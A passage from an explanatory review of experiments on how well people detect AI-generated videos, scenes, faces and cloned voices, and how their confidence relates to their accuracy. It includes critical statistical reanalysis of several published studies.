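Ten points more certainty went with a sharing rating about 0.07 higher when people thought a clip was human-made, but about 0.06 lower when they thought it was AI-generated. These figures reflect certainty more than overconfidence, because the analysis controlled for the clip's true source and the participant's answer, which together determine whether the answer was right. People seem slightly more willing to share a clip they feel sure is real, whether or not their certainty is justified.

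These are all correlations. Someone who tends to choose high numbers would rate both certainty and sharing highly, and asking people where a clip came from just before asking whether they would share it may have changed their answers. Sharing a generated clip also doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, since people may send it as a joke or to ask what others think.

### Landscapes, buildings and interiors

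The other 2025 experiment used still pictures without people. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, recruited 104 German-speaking adults in April 2025, largely through professional networks and social media. Each participant judged the same 50 pictures with no time limit and rated their confidence from 0 ("not confident at all") to 100 ("very confident"). Half the pictures were photographs from free image libraries, and the rest came from five openly available generators, five from each.

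Participants were 63.7% accurate. They recognised 68.2% of the AI pictures and 59.1% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 0.70 and a c of −0.12, a slight lean toward "AI". (The abstract presents 63.7% as the share of AI pictures that people recognised, but it covers both kinds.) Average confidence on the AI pictures was 68.7, half a point from the share recognised. The results for each generator look very different:

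| Generator | Pictures recognised as AI | Average confidence | Gap | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 86.7% | 71.2 | −16 | 0.67 |
| Playground v2 | 82.7% | 71.2 | −11 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74.2% | 69.0 | −5 | 0.63 |
| Playground v2.5 | 68.3% | 66.7 | −2 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 29.0% | 65.4 | +36 | 0.42 |

Confidence closely matched accuracy on average because moderate underconfidence on four generators offset severe overconfidence on FLUX.1-dev.

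The type 2 AUROC of 0.42 means that people tended to be more confident when they were wrong about FLUX.1-dev pictures than when they were right. Every picture in the table is synthetic, so the wrong answer was always "real". On the other four generators, people who answered "AI" were more confident than people who answered "real". Among the most confident answers about FLUX.1-dev pictures, confidence exceeded accuracy by almost 80 points. The simplest explanation is that people felt sure when a picture looked very much like a photograph or very much like AI output, and the FLUX.1-dev pictures looked very much like photographs. Participants could also explain why they thought a picture was AI-generated. Only 35 of the 511 explanations concerned FLUX.1-dev, and several of those said that the picture looked too perfect or felt wrong, without naming a definite flaw.

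Högemann and colleagues call the FLUX.1-dev result exploratory because five pictures are a small sample of what a generator can produce. In their analysis, differences between pictures accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether an answer was right, and differences between participants for less than 1%. As a result, the 5,200 judgments carried about as much information as 197 independent ones. FLUX.1-dev was still reliably harder than three of the other generators, though not reliably harder than Playground v2.5.

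As in the video experiment, the rating scale makes low ratings hard to interpret. When people rated their confidence between 0 and 60, they were right 53% to 60% of the time. Högemann and colleagues interpret this as underconfidence, but the same result would be expected if low ratings meant "I'm guessing". At ratings above 70, confidence nearly matched accuracy for every generator except FLUX.1-dev.

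It is unclear whether scenes are generally harder to judge than people. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online game with over 12,500 players. Players were right 62% of the time overall, and did best on portraits and poorly on natural and urban landscapes. Cooke and colleagues had found the opposite, with 46.6% accuracy on faces and 54.4% on landscapes. Their faces came from GANs that specialised in faces, so the difference may be due more to the generators than to the subjects.

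### Experience, self-rated skill and age

In both experiments, people with more AI experience scored somewhat better, but their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Xue and colleagues found that participants with higher self-rated AI literacy were better at spotting generated clips but more overconfident on all three measures, especially overestimation. People who used AI tools more showed the same pattern.

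The link with AI literacy is not very surprising, because the questionnaire asked participants to rate themselves. They rated three statements, such as "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a 'real human'", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone who agrees with that statement already claims to be good at telling AI apart, so expecting a high score is almost the same claim. The result does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because participants received no teaching and the questionnaire did not test what they knew.

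Högemann and colleagues compared people who had used AI image tools with people who had not. The users got slightly more pictures right (32.4 of 50 against 30.9) but had a worse Brier score (0.280 against 0.228, where lower is better). The researchers infer that experienced people may be overconfident. That is possible, but a Brier score does not show whether confidence was too high or too low. It also heavily penalises a correct guess given with a confidence of 0, so the groups may differ partly in how they used the bottom of the scale. Participants overall scored 0.259, worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by giving a confidence of 50 for every picture.

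Older participants scored lower in both experiments. In the video experiment, where the average self-estimate can be compared with the score, their self-estimates were not correspondingly lower, and older age was associated with all three kinds of overconfidence.

### Did confidence fall as generators improved?

Confidence fell on the harder pictures, but by much less than accuracy. The share of AI pictures that people recognised as AI was 58 points lower for FLUX.1-dev than for Kolors, while confidence was 6 points lower. The two versions of Playground are a closer comparison, since one succeeded the other. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the newer version and confidence was 4.5 points lower, though with only five pictures from each version, the difference in accuracy could be chance.

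AI images have become harder to recognise, while people's general confidence in recognising them has risen over roughly the same period. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das found that American adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Conjointly, a market research firm, reports in *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* that 31% of respondents to its surveys felt confident or extremely confident in June 2023 that they could tell AI images from real ones. By September 2025, when 301 American adults judged pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and did poorly, the share was 42%.

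People report similar confidence about video. Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* reports a poll of 1,000 adults from November 2025, the month when Xue and colleagues collected their data. It found that 26% were somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated videos, 34% fairly confident and 11% completely confident. These answers can't be compared with an accuracy rate, and someone who expects to get 62% right might reasonably choose "somewhat confident". Complete confidence is harder to justify, since the highest-scoring fifth of participants in the video experiment got 82% right, partly by luck.

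### Viewing time and recent exposure

People usually scroll past pictures and clips faster than participants in these experiments judged them. In *Perceptual Judgments of Video Authenticity*, Davodi, Barrington, Farid and Cooper (2026) studied viewing time and confidence. Xue and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that accuracy varies with the length of a video. In *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, an experiment on still faces, accuracy rose with longer viewing for face swaps but fell for StyleGAN faces. Extra time presumably helps only when an image contains a flaw that viewers can find.

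What people have just watched can also change their confidence. In *seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, one group first watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos and the other watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The group that had seen the AI videos reported more doubt that the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgment.

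## AI-generated faces mistaken for real ones

People did somewhat better than chance on generated scenes, but they do worse than chance on one widely studied set of synthetic faces, because they call the synthetic faces human more often than the real ones. Psychologists call this hyperrealism. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) found it when White Americans judged White faces, and also reported that the people who made the most errors were the most confident. Other researchers still repeat the confidence claim, for instance in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). The evidence for hyperrealism in these faces is strong, but the evidence for the confidence claim is much weaker because it mostly reflects how often people answered "human".

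### The experiment

The faces came from a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid, in which 315 people judged real and StyleGAN2 faces of several races. Accuracy averaged 48.2%, about what guessing would give. Miller and colleagues suspected that the results differed by race. They had checked about a thousand pictures from StyleGAN2's training set, and about 69% showed White people. A generator trained mostly on White faces might produce especially convincing ones. When they reanalysed the 2022 answers by race, they found hyperrealism only for White faces.

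They then recruited 124 White American adults through Prolific to test whether people notice these errors. Each participant saw 50 synthetic and 50 real White faces, all male or all female, with no time limit. The real photographs came from StyleGAN2's training data, and Nightingale and Farid had matched them to the synthetic faces in gender, posture and expression. After each face, participants answered "human" or "AI" and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("completely").

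| Faces | Synthetic faces called human | Real faces called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 experiment, White | 69.5% | 52.2% | −0.59 |
| 2022 experiment, non-White | 50.5% | 51.3% | about 0 |
| New experiment, White | 65.9% | 51.1% | −0.49 |

Accuracy in the new experiment was 42.6%. Participants had a slight bias toward answering "human" (c was about +0.2), but this bias alone can't produce hyperrealism, because it raises the share of "human" answers for both real and AI-generated faces. A negative d′ means that people responded to an actual difference between the two kinds of face but interpreted it backwards. Four of the five faces most often judged human were AI-generated, and four of the five most often judged AI were real. One real man's photograph looked AI-generated to 90% of its viewers.

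Nightingale and Farid had removed synthetic faces with obvious flaws, so these results apply to selected pictures. But they screened faces of every race the same way, so screening can't explain why hyperrealism appeared only for White faces.

### The averageness explanation

Miller and colleagues explain hyperrealism with face-space theory, which Valentine proposed in 1991. In this theory, people represent each face as a point in a multidimensional space, according to how far it differs from the average face. Ordinary faces cluster near the centre and distinctive ones lie further out. Average faces also tend to seem familiar, attractive and easy to forget. Because a generator tends to reproduce whatever is most common in its training pictures, the researchers expected StyleGAN2's White faces to lie close to the centre.

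To test this, they asked 610 other people to rate the same 200 faces. Each person rated a single quality, such as attractiveness, without knowing that some faces were synthetic. The researchers then used all 14 qualities together to predict how often the original participants had judged each face human. Six of the qualities show how the explanation works:

| Quality, rated 0 to 100 | Synthetic | Real | Faces with more of it were | Effect on viewers |
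|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | 71.1 | 50.2 | called human more often | misled them |
| Familiar | 31.6 | 21.9 | called human more often | misled them |
| Memorable | 43.9 | 55.3 | called human less often | misled them |
| Attractive | 56.7 | 41.6 | called human less often | helped them |
| Consistent light and shadow | 62.8 | 47.3 | called human less often | helped them |
| Distinctive | 39.9 | 52.6 | called human about as often | none |

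Viewers treated good proportions as a sign of a real person, although the synthetic faces were better proportioned. This mistake contributed more to hyperrealism than all the others combined. Useful cues, including symmetry, reduced hyperrealism but did not eliminate it.

A computer model that used only the average ratings of the 14 qualities classified 188 of the 200 faces correctly, far more than viewers did. Ordinary people could see the differences between real and AI-generated faces but misinterpreted them.

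The ratings support only part of the explanation. Synthetic faces did look more average, since raters thought they would stand out less in a crowd. But after the model accounted for the other qualities, distinctiveness was not associated with whether viewers judged a face human. If averageness caused the errors, it did so indirectly, by making faces look well proportioned and familiar. "Well proportioned" is a vague quality, and some raters may have used it for any face that looked normal.

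### Were the least accurate people the most confident?

Miller and colleagues predicted that people who were bad at detecting AI faces would be less confident. As predicted, people who made more errors on real faces were less confident (r = −0.235), but those who made more errors on synthetic faces were more confident (r = +0.385). The researchers concluded that overconfidence makes hyperrealism worse and linked the result to the Dunning–Kruger effect.

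However, the two correlations have opposite signs only because an error on a synthetic face is a "human" answer, while an error on a real face is an "AI" answer. More confident people answered "human" more often for both kinds of face.

Suppose that Clara calls 80% of synthetic faces and 65% of real faces human, while David calls 50% and 32% human. They are about equally bad at telling the two apart, with d′ of about −0.46 and −0.47 and accuracy of 42.5% and 41%. But Clara makes far more errors on synthetic faces and far fewer on real ones. If people like Clara tend to be more confident than people like David, an experimenter will find the same two correlations that Miller and colleagues found, even though confidence is unrelated to ability.

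The published figures give a rough idea of how much of the result this accounts for. The spread of participants' scores follows from the reported test statistics, and if each person was about equally confident on both kinds of face, the correlations for all 100 answers follow too:

| Confidence correlated with | r |
|---|---|
| "Human" answers to synthetic faces | +0.385 |
| "Human" answers to real faces | +0.235 |
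| All "human" answers | about +0.37 |
| All errors | about +0.17 |

So confidence was linked mainly with answering "human". Its correlation with total errors was weak (0.17) and, in a sample of 124 people, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The least accurate people may have been slightly more confident than the rest, but these data don't establish it.

Miller and colleagues worry that someone who is sure about a fake profile picture won't check it. This worry is reasonable, since the most confident participants accepted the most synthetic faces, but those participants also wrongly rejected the fewest real ones. If 5% of a website's profile pictures were synthetic, Clara would be right about 63% of all the pictures and David about 33%. Xue and colleagues, who tested generated videos, also found a link between overprecision and "human-made" answers, though a very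 small one.

It isn't clear why confident people answered "human" more often. Some people may notice few oddities in any face and so feel sure. Others may look harder, find something odd in nearly every picture and trust their judgment less.

### Misleading cues and self-knowledge

Miller and colleagues also calculated meta-d′ for each participant. It was negative for 59% of them, meaning that they tended to be more confident when wrong than when right. It was also lower among people with a lower d′ (r = 0.479). The researchers sorted everyone by whether each measure was above or below zero:

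| | Meta-d′ below 0 | Meta-d′ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| d′ below 0 | 51% | 23% |
| d′ above 0 | 8% | 18% |

They conclude that the poorest performers were the least aware of their errors. These people's confidence was a bad guide to their accuracy, but that doesn't show they had a separate problem with self-knowledge.

Someone who thinks that well-proportioned faces are human will answer "human" with low confidence when a face is slightly well proportioned and with high confidence when it is very well proportioned. If the synthetic faces are the better-proportioned ones, the more confident answers are more likely to be wrong, even though the ratings accurately reflect how strongly each face struck the person as human.

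Under signal detection theory, someone with a d′ of −0.49 and no bias toward either answer would be right about half the time when a face fell at their cut-off, but only about a third of the time when their impression was 1.5 standard deviations beyond it. If their confidence perfectly tracked the strength of their impressions, their meta-d′ would therefore also be −0.49.

By that standard, the participants' insight was not especially poor. About 74% of them had a negative d′, so if their ratings had tracked their impressions perfectly, about 74% should also have had a negative meta-d′. The observed share was 59%. This doesn't prove that their insight was good, because meta-d′ is a noisy measure for one person, and noise pushes the share toward 50%. Miller, Steward and colleagues divided each person's 100 answers by kind of face, answer and five bands of confidence (*Supplemental Materials*),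 which makes 20 groups with an average of five answers each. With so few answers per group, chance will have given many people whose true meta-d′ was near zero an estimate on the wrong side of zero.

Even if these objections are right, participants were overconfident in a more basic sense. Their average confidence was 64.8 out of 100 for synthetic faces and 64.6 for real ones, but they correctly identified only 34% of the synthetic faces and 51% of the real ones. They were about 22 points overconfident if they meant these ratings as probabilities, and about 40 points if they used 0 to mean a pure guess. The overconfidence is large under either reading of the scale, which was not the case for the generated videos.

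Xue and colleagues and Högemann and colleagues also collected similar ratings on the same scale, although their participants were right more than 60% of the time. Participants judging the StyleGAN2 faces did not know that their cues were useless and, without feedback on their answers, could not find out. They misjudged the difficulty of the test, but this is not evidence that the worst performers had less insight than everyone else.

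Confidence tracks accuracy better when the cues are good. In Kramer's *Face matching and metacognition* (2023), 220 people judged whether pairs of photographs of real faces showed the same person. Kramer measured their skill on one test and their insight, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, on another, so that chance on a single test could not affect both measures. More skilled people showed greater insight. Average sensitivity (d′) on the insight test was 1.09, so for most people strong impressions were usually correct. Kramer cautions that the experiment does not separate skill from performance, so skilled people may be better at monitoring themselves, or they may have found the photographs easier and had clearer impressions to report.

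### Super-recognisers and a headline about overconfidence

Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, tested whether super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, are also better at spotting synthetic ones. They compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers who were above average at recognising faces but not exceptional. Everyone judged 200 White faces, half of them synthetic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Bitdefender, a security company, reports that the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2.

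*Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the super-recognisers were 57.3% accurate and the volunteers 50.7%. The super-recognisers also beat a typical sample by 15 points, which puts that sample at about 42%, almost the same as Miller and colleagues' participants. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 283 super-recognisers and 381 other people on GAN faces. Super-recognisers also did better there before training, scoring at chance while typical viewers scored below it, according to Scimex's *'Super-recognisers' could be trained to better spot AI-generated faces*.

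Dunn and colleagues also used neural networks built to identify faces to place each picture in a face space, where average-looking faces lie near the centre. The synthetic faces lay closer to the centre than the real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI if it lay near the centre. The volunteers showed no such tendency and relied more on age, often assuming that older-looking people were real. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy, but pooling the volunteers' answers did not, which makes sense if the volunteers were mostly guessing.

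The two universities behind the work publicised it as a finding about overconfidence. Gilbert (2026) wrote UNSW Sydney's release, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*. The Australian National University's release has the same headline, and in it Dunn says that people's confidence was consistent even when their performance did not match it.

The experiment could have tested that claim, because participants rated their confidence in every answer. But the release gives no average confidence rating to compare with accuracy, and the paper's abstract does not mention confidence. The release opens by stating that most people believe they can spot AI faces, but ratings of single answers don't directly measure that belief about general ability. Dawel, a co-author, suggests that people get a false sense of confidence from popular tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E, whose faces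 are less realistic. This may be right, but neither the release nor the abstract describes a test of it.

In the only confidence result the coverage describes, super-recognisers were more likely to be right when they felt confident, while the volunteers' confidence had no relationship with their accuracy. Good face recognisers therefore had some idea of which answers to trust, which is more encouraging than the headline.

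The volunteers' lack of insight is also weaker evidence of poor self-judgement than it seems. At 50.7% accuracy, their d′ was close to 0, so their insight had to be close to 0 too. The super-recognisers could tell real and AI-generated faces apart slightly, so their confidence could track their accuracy. The comparison doesn't show that super-recognisers are better at judging themselves, because they were also better at the task. A researcher could separate the two skills by giving each group faces on which both scored about equally well, then comparing how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

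If Dunn and colleagues' volunteers gave ratings like those in the 2023 experiment, they were overconfident by 14 points or more. Dunn's remark in the release suggests that their ratings were roughly similar. The headline may well be true, but the published summaries contain no number to support it.

### Faces from newer generators

StyleGAN2, which dates from about 2020, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), whereas most current image generators are diffusion models. A GAN trains one network to produce pictures and another to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and generates a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

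Diffusion faces have not shown hyperrealism in direct tests. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (McGuire and colleagues, 2026) compares real faces with faces from StyleGAN2 and from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people judged 96 faces with 58.4% accuracy and found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) also tested Firefly faces. Its participants called 73.6% of the real faces real, compared with 42.7% of the synthetic ones.

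This comparison also counts against the averageness explanation. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) measured the 1,200 faces from which McGuire and colleagues had drawn their pictures, using 478 points on each face to calculate how far its shape was from the average real face of the same race and gender. The average distance was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for GAN faces and 0.047 for diffusion faces, so both kinds of synthetic face were more average than the real ones by almost the same amount. If averageness made faces look real, the diffusion faces should have fooled people about as often as the GAN faces, but people found them less realistic.

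Averageness didn't predict which individual faces fooled people either. Within each source, race and gender, viewers were about as accurate on the most average faces as on the least average ones. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that the averageness people perceive may differ from what a computer can measure. They measured only face shape, not skin texture or lighting, which viewers also use. The two results are compatible if StyleGAN2 faces look average in ways that shape does not capture, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

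Hyperrealism may also have disappeared because the diffusion experiments used faces of several races, whereas Miller and colleagues used only White faces and White viewers. But even White synthetic faces don't always look hyperreal. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, showed 54 people synthetic White faces from Generated Photos, a website that sells such portraits, and matched real photographs from a research collection. They made the pictures grey and cropped out the hair and background. Participants correctly identified 64.9% of the synthetic faces and 64.7% of the real ones, with no bias toward either answer (c = 0.003).

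Newer AI-generated faces can still be hard to spot. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could not tell synthetic pictures from photographs even when they knew the face.

Sulimani and colleagues also asked about confidence, but only once, after the last face. Confidence averaged 3.52 on a six-point scale and had no significant relationship with accuracy. The paper gives the correlation as −0.46 with a p-value of .740, which can't both be right for 54 people. A correlation of −0.046 would fit that p-value. With only 32 faces per person, the correlation would have been weak even if people had a good sense of their own ability.

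## Cloned voices and AI faces judged by the same people

People's confidence has been similar across very different tests, but each test used different people. Ivory and colleagues had the same 172 people judge both faces and voices. The participants were much better at faces but equally confident about both. Those who were confident about faces were usually confident about voices too, which suggests that a confidence rating depends more on the person than on how hard the item is. Ivory and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that skill may not carry over from faces to voices, and that people may have insight into their judgments of faces but not of voices.

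### The experiment

The participants were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 30, recruited through Prolific. Each judged 40 faces and 40 voices. Half the faces were photographs, and the rest were generated by Adobe Firefly. Half the voices were recordings of real speakers, and the rest were voice clones, synthetic speech that copies a particular person's voice, made with ElevenLabs' speech-generation tools.

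Each face stayed on screen for 2.75 seconds, the average length of the voice clips, and participants could play each voice only once. Nobody heard both a speaker and that speaker's clone. Before each task, participants studied eight labelled examples and did three practice items with feedback, but got no feedback during the test. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("extremely confident").

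| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| d′ | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| c | +0.24 | +0.07 |
| Average confidence | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Confidence when right | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Confidence when wrong | 3.51 | 3.74 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Participants leaned toward "real" in both tasks, calling 58% of the faces and 53% of the voices real. The published values of c, −0.24 and −0.07, are negative because Ivory and colleagues treat real items as the signal.

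Accuracy was 11.5 points lower for voices than for faces, while confidence was 0.05 higher on a five-point scale. That scale can set only rough limits on how overconfident people were. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, average confidence was 69% for faces and 70% for voices. If 1 means a coin flip, it was 84% and 85%. Depending on which reading is right, participants were overconfident by 3 to 19 points about faces and by 16 to 31 points about voices.

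### Confidence as a personal habit

Participants' average confidence on faces strongly predicted their average confidence on voices (R² = .66, a correlation of about 0.81), but their skill on faces hardly predicted their skill on voices (R² = .02, p = .053, a correlation of about 0.15). Someone who mostly rated their confidence as four on faces would probably do the same on voices, regardless of their skill on either.

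The correlation may reflect a general level of self-assurance that people bring to any judgment, or a preference for a particular part of the rating scale. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants used the same five buttons with the same labels for both tasks, in a session of about half an hour. A researcher could separate them by having people bet money on their answers in one task and rate their confidence in the other. If the correlation remained, it would be hard to attribute to a preference for part of the scale.

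The contrast between .66 and .02 also exaggerates the difference between confidence and skill. A person's average of 40 confidence ratings is a stable number, but their score on 40 near-chance judgments is mostly luck. If everyone had the same 54% chance of judging each voice correctly, their scores would still have a standard deviation of

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 40) ≈ 7.9 percentage points

The published margin of error implies an actual standard deviation of about 8.7 points. Luck could therefore account for about 80% of the variance in voice scores and, by the same calculation, about 43% of the variance in face scores. With this much noise, people's scores on the two tasks would correlate at only about 0.33 even if their underlying skills matched perfectly. The observed correlation is 0.15, almost half of that.

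Ivory and colleagues argue that a general ability to detect synthetic media should have produced a correlation between the two tasks, even though one was harder. They also calculate that a correlation this small would need 387 people to reach statistical significance, and conclude that it would have little practical importance. But scores on a short, noisy test can be barely correlated even when the underlying skills are moderately correlated, so these data are compatible with anything from no shared skill to a great deal of it. Ivory and colleagues suggest that forensic experts should testify only about the medium in which they have shown expertise. That advice is sensible mainly because nobody has demonstrated that the skill transfers between media, though this experiment doesn't rule it out.

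### Did people know which voices they had got right?

Participants had some insight into their accuracy on faces by both measures. They were more confident when right (3.83) than when wrong (3.51), and the type 2 AUROC of 0.59 was reliably above the 0.5 that would mean no insight.

For voices, the measures conflict. Participants were again slightly more confident when right (3.83) than when wrong (3.74), a statistically significant difference. But the type 2 AUROC was 0.48, significantly below 0.5, which would mean that people tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

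Both can be true, because an average depends on how far apart the ratings are, while the AUROC depends only on which is higher. Suppose Ella rates all her right answers 4. She has 20 wrong answers, and rates eleven of them 5 and nine of them 2. Her average is 4 when right and 3.65 when wrong, so she looks as if she can tell when she is right. But a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only 45% of the time, so her AUROC is 0.45.

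The published results would require a fair number of people like Ella, who are either very sure or very unsure when they are wrong, but Ivory and colleagues do not report such a pattern. Given how widely the ratings were spread, a gap of 0.09 would normally go with an AUROC of about 0.53. The calculation could also be responsible, because right and wrong answers often have the same rating on a five-point scale, and counting those ties as less than half would lower the AUROC. Ivory and colleagues do not describe how they counted ties, but other researchers could check using the published data.

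According to the abstract, confidence tracked accuracy for faces but not for voices. This is a fair practical summary, since a gap of 0.09 on a five-point scale is too small to help anyone decide which voices to doubt. The paper's stronger claim, that people were often more confident in their wrong answers about voices, is not safe to rely on while the two measures disagree.

People may be just as good at monitoring themselves with voices as with faces, but have less to go on because the voice task was much harder. The abstract's suggestion that insight may be specific to one medium therefore doesn't follow from the results. Even a person whose confidence perfectly followed the strength of their impressions would have a type 2 AUROC of only about 0.53 at the voice task's d′ of 0.20, compared with about 0.64 at the face task's d′ of 0.85. That difference of 0.11 is the same as the difference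 between the observed values, 0.48 for voices and 0.59 for faces.

### How hard are cloned voices to detect?

The voice clips came from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cloned the voices of 40 speakers with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool, using about four minutes of recordings of each, and had the clones read sentences from a standard passage. In October 2024, 50 British residents judged the clones alongside recordings of the same 40 speakers. The listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, and their sensitivity (d′ = 0.10) was not reliably different from zero.

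Another 50 people heard the same real voices alongside generic ElevenLabs voices, which do not copy a specific person. These were much easier to spot. Listeners called 41% of them human, compared with 81% of the real voices, and d′ was 1.30.

Clones were therefore about as convincing as real voices, but not more so. Lavan and colleagues looked for the hyperrealism reported for StyleGAN2 faces and did not find it on average, although some individual clones sounded more real than the people they copied.

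Lavan and colleagues also removed background noise, long silences and breaths from every clip, both real and cloned. They wanted recordings without obvious flaws, since a fraudster would tidy up a clone too, but the editing also removed signs of a real person. It casts doubt on one of Ivory and colleagues' findings, that people who said they had listened for breathing were slightly more accurate, because the clips should have contained hardly any breaths. With eight cues tested, one weak link could easily be chance.

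Less heavily edited recordings are easier to judge. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the same cloning tool on 220 American speakers who had recorded themselves at home or elsewhere. Their 300 listeners recognised 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of about 0.73. Listeners never misjudged six of the recordings, all of which were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

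Listeners were also more accurate on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though the unscripted clips tended to be longer. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep a suspicious caller talking.

Someone who gets a call from a relative in trouble is more likely to wonder "is that really her?" than "is this voice synthetic?". Barrington and colleagues tested this too. Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that any of the voices were AI-generated:

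| Pair of clips | Median share judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |

Listeners were good at telling similar people apart but usually accepted a clone as the original. However, they did not know any of the speakers. Lavan and colleagues point out that people recognise the voices of partners and friends very reliably, so a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original well.

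Older synthetic speech was easier to detect. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people on English and Mandarin speech from VITS, a publicly available text-to-speech model. Each language had a single female speaker. People who heard one clip at a time were right 70% of the time. Those who heard the real and synthetic versions of a sentence together picked out the fake 86% of the time. People who get a suspicious call rarely have a genuine recording of the same words for comparison.

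Hearing five labelled fakes beforehand helped only slightly. In a later experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not improve their ability to tell those voices from real ones.

### Other confidence ratings for voices

Mai and colleagues collected confidence ratings, but their published scores can't show whether people were overconfident. They converted each rating to a probability between 50% and 100%, then scored a right answer as that probability and a wrong answer as one minus it. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always 75% sure averages 0.60. So does someone who is right 60% of the time and always completely sure, even though the first person is overconfident by 5 percentage points and the second by 40.

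Two experiments from 2026 report a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, but both have serious weaknesses. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans 16 openings of scam calls, half read by people and half by voices from Play.ht, a commercial speech generator. Accuracy was 37.5%, which they describe as below chance, but this score can't be compared with 50% because they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. Their estimate of d′, a measure of how well listeners told the two kinds of voice apart, was about zero.

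Listeners judged six of the eight AI clips to be human more often than AI. For three of those six, their most common confidence rating was "very confident", while for the two AI clips they mostly identified correctly, it was only "somewhat confident". This hints that people were surest when they were wrong, but it rests on only eight clips. Many listeners explained that they took pauses and filler words as proof of a human speaker, which could have misled them because the researchers had written both into the AI scripts too.

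Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, had 47 Americans mark the parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial. The synthetic speech came from six generators, including ElevenLabs. The researchers call the listeners overconfident because their average confidence was 71.5% and their accuracy was 60%. But the 71.5% is how sure individuals were of their own markings, while the 60% is the share of clips that the whole group classified correctly when the researchers pooled its markings. A fully synthetic clip counted as correctly classified only if the group's marks covered more than 70% of it. None of the five such clips met that threshold, although listeners had marked parts of every one as artificial.

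People can do much better when they can also see the speaker. In *What I See is What I Hear*, 31 hearing participants caught 90.3% of the video clips in which only the voice was fake. Deaf participants who did not use cochlear implants caught 41.2%, no better than the rate at which they wrongly rejected real clips. Hearing participants' high confidence ratings roughly matched their accuracy in this experiment. So people are not always overconfident about fake voices, and the large gap in Ivory and colleagues' data applies to short, cleaned-up clips of strangers.

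### Do people assume that voices are real?

Ivory and colleagues connect the tendency to answer "real" to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014. According to the theory, people assume that what they see and hear is authentic unless something makes them suspicious. A listener who notices nothing wrong with a voice will therefore call it real, even though a good clone would also have no noticeable flaws.

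Experimenters usually tell participants that some of the items are fake, which should make them suspicious. Ivory and colleagues conclude that the lean toward "real" may be even stronger in daily life. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test in these experiments, because it can explain a lean toward "real" as the default persisting despite the warning, and the absence of a lean as an effect of the warning.

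Results for voices are mixed. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, 54 Spanish and Japanese speakers recognised authentic voices better than synthetic ones, as truth-default theory would predict. But Mai and colleagues' listeners leaned slightly toward answering "fake", and so did the players of an online listening game in Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). The game drew 1,768 people and used 138 speech systems, and players learned the right answer after every clip.

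| Experiment | Synthetic voices | Real voices called real | Synthetic voices called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | VITS | 67.8% | 27.0% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 64.1% | 28.8% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
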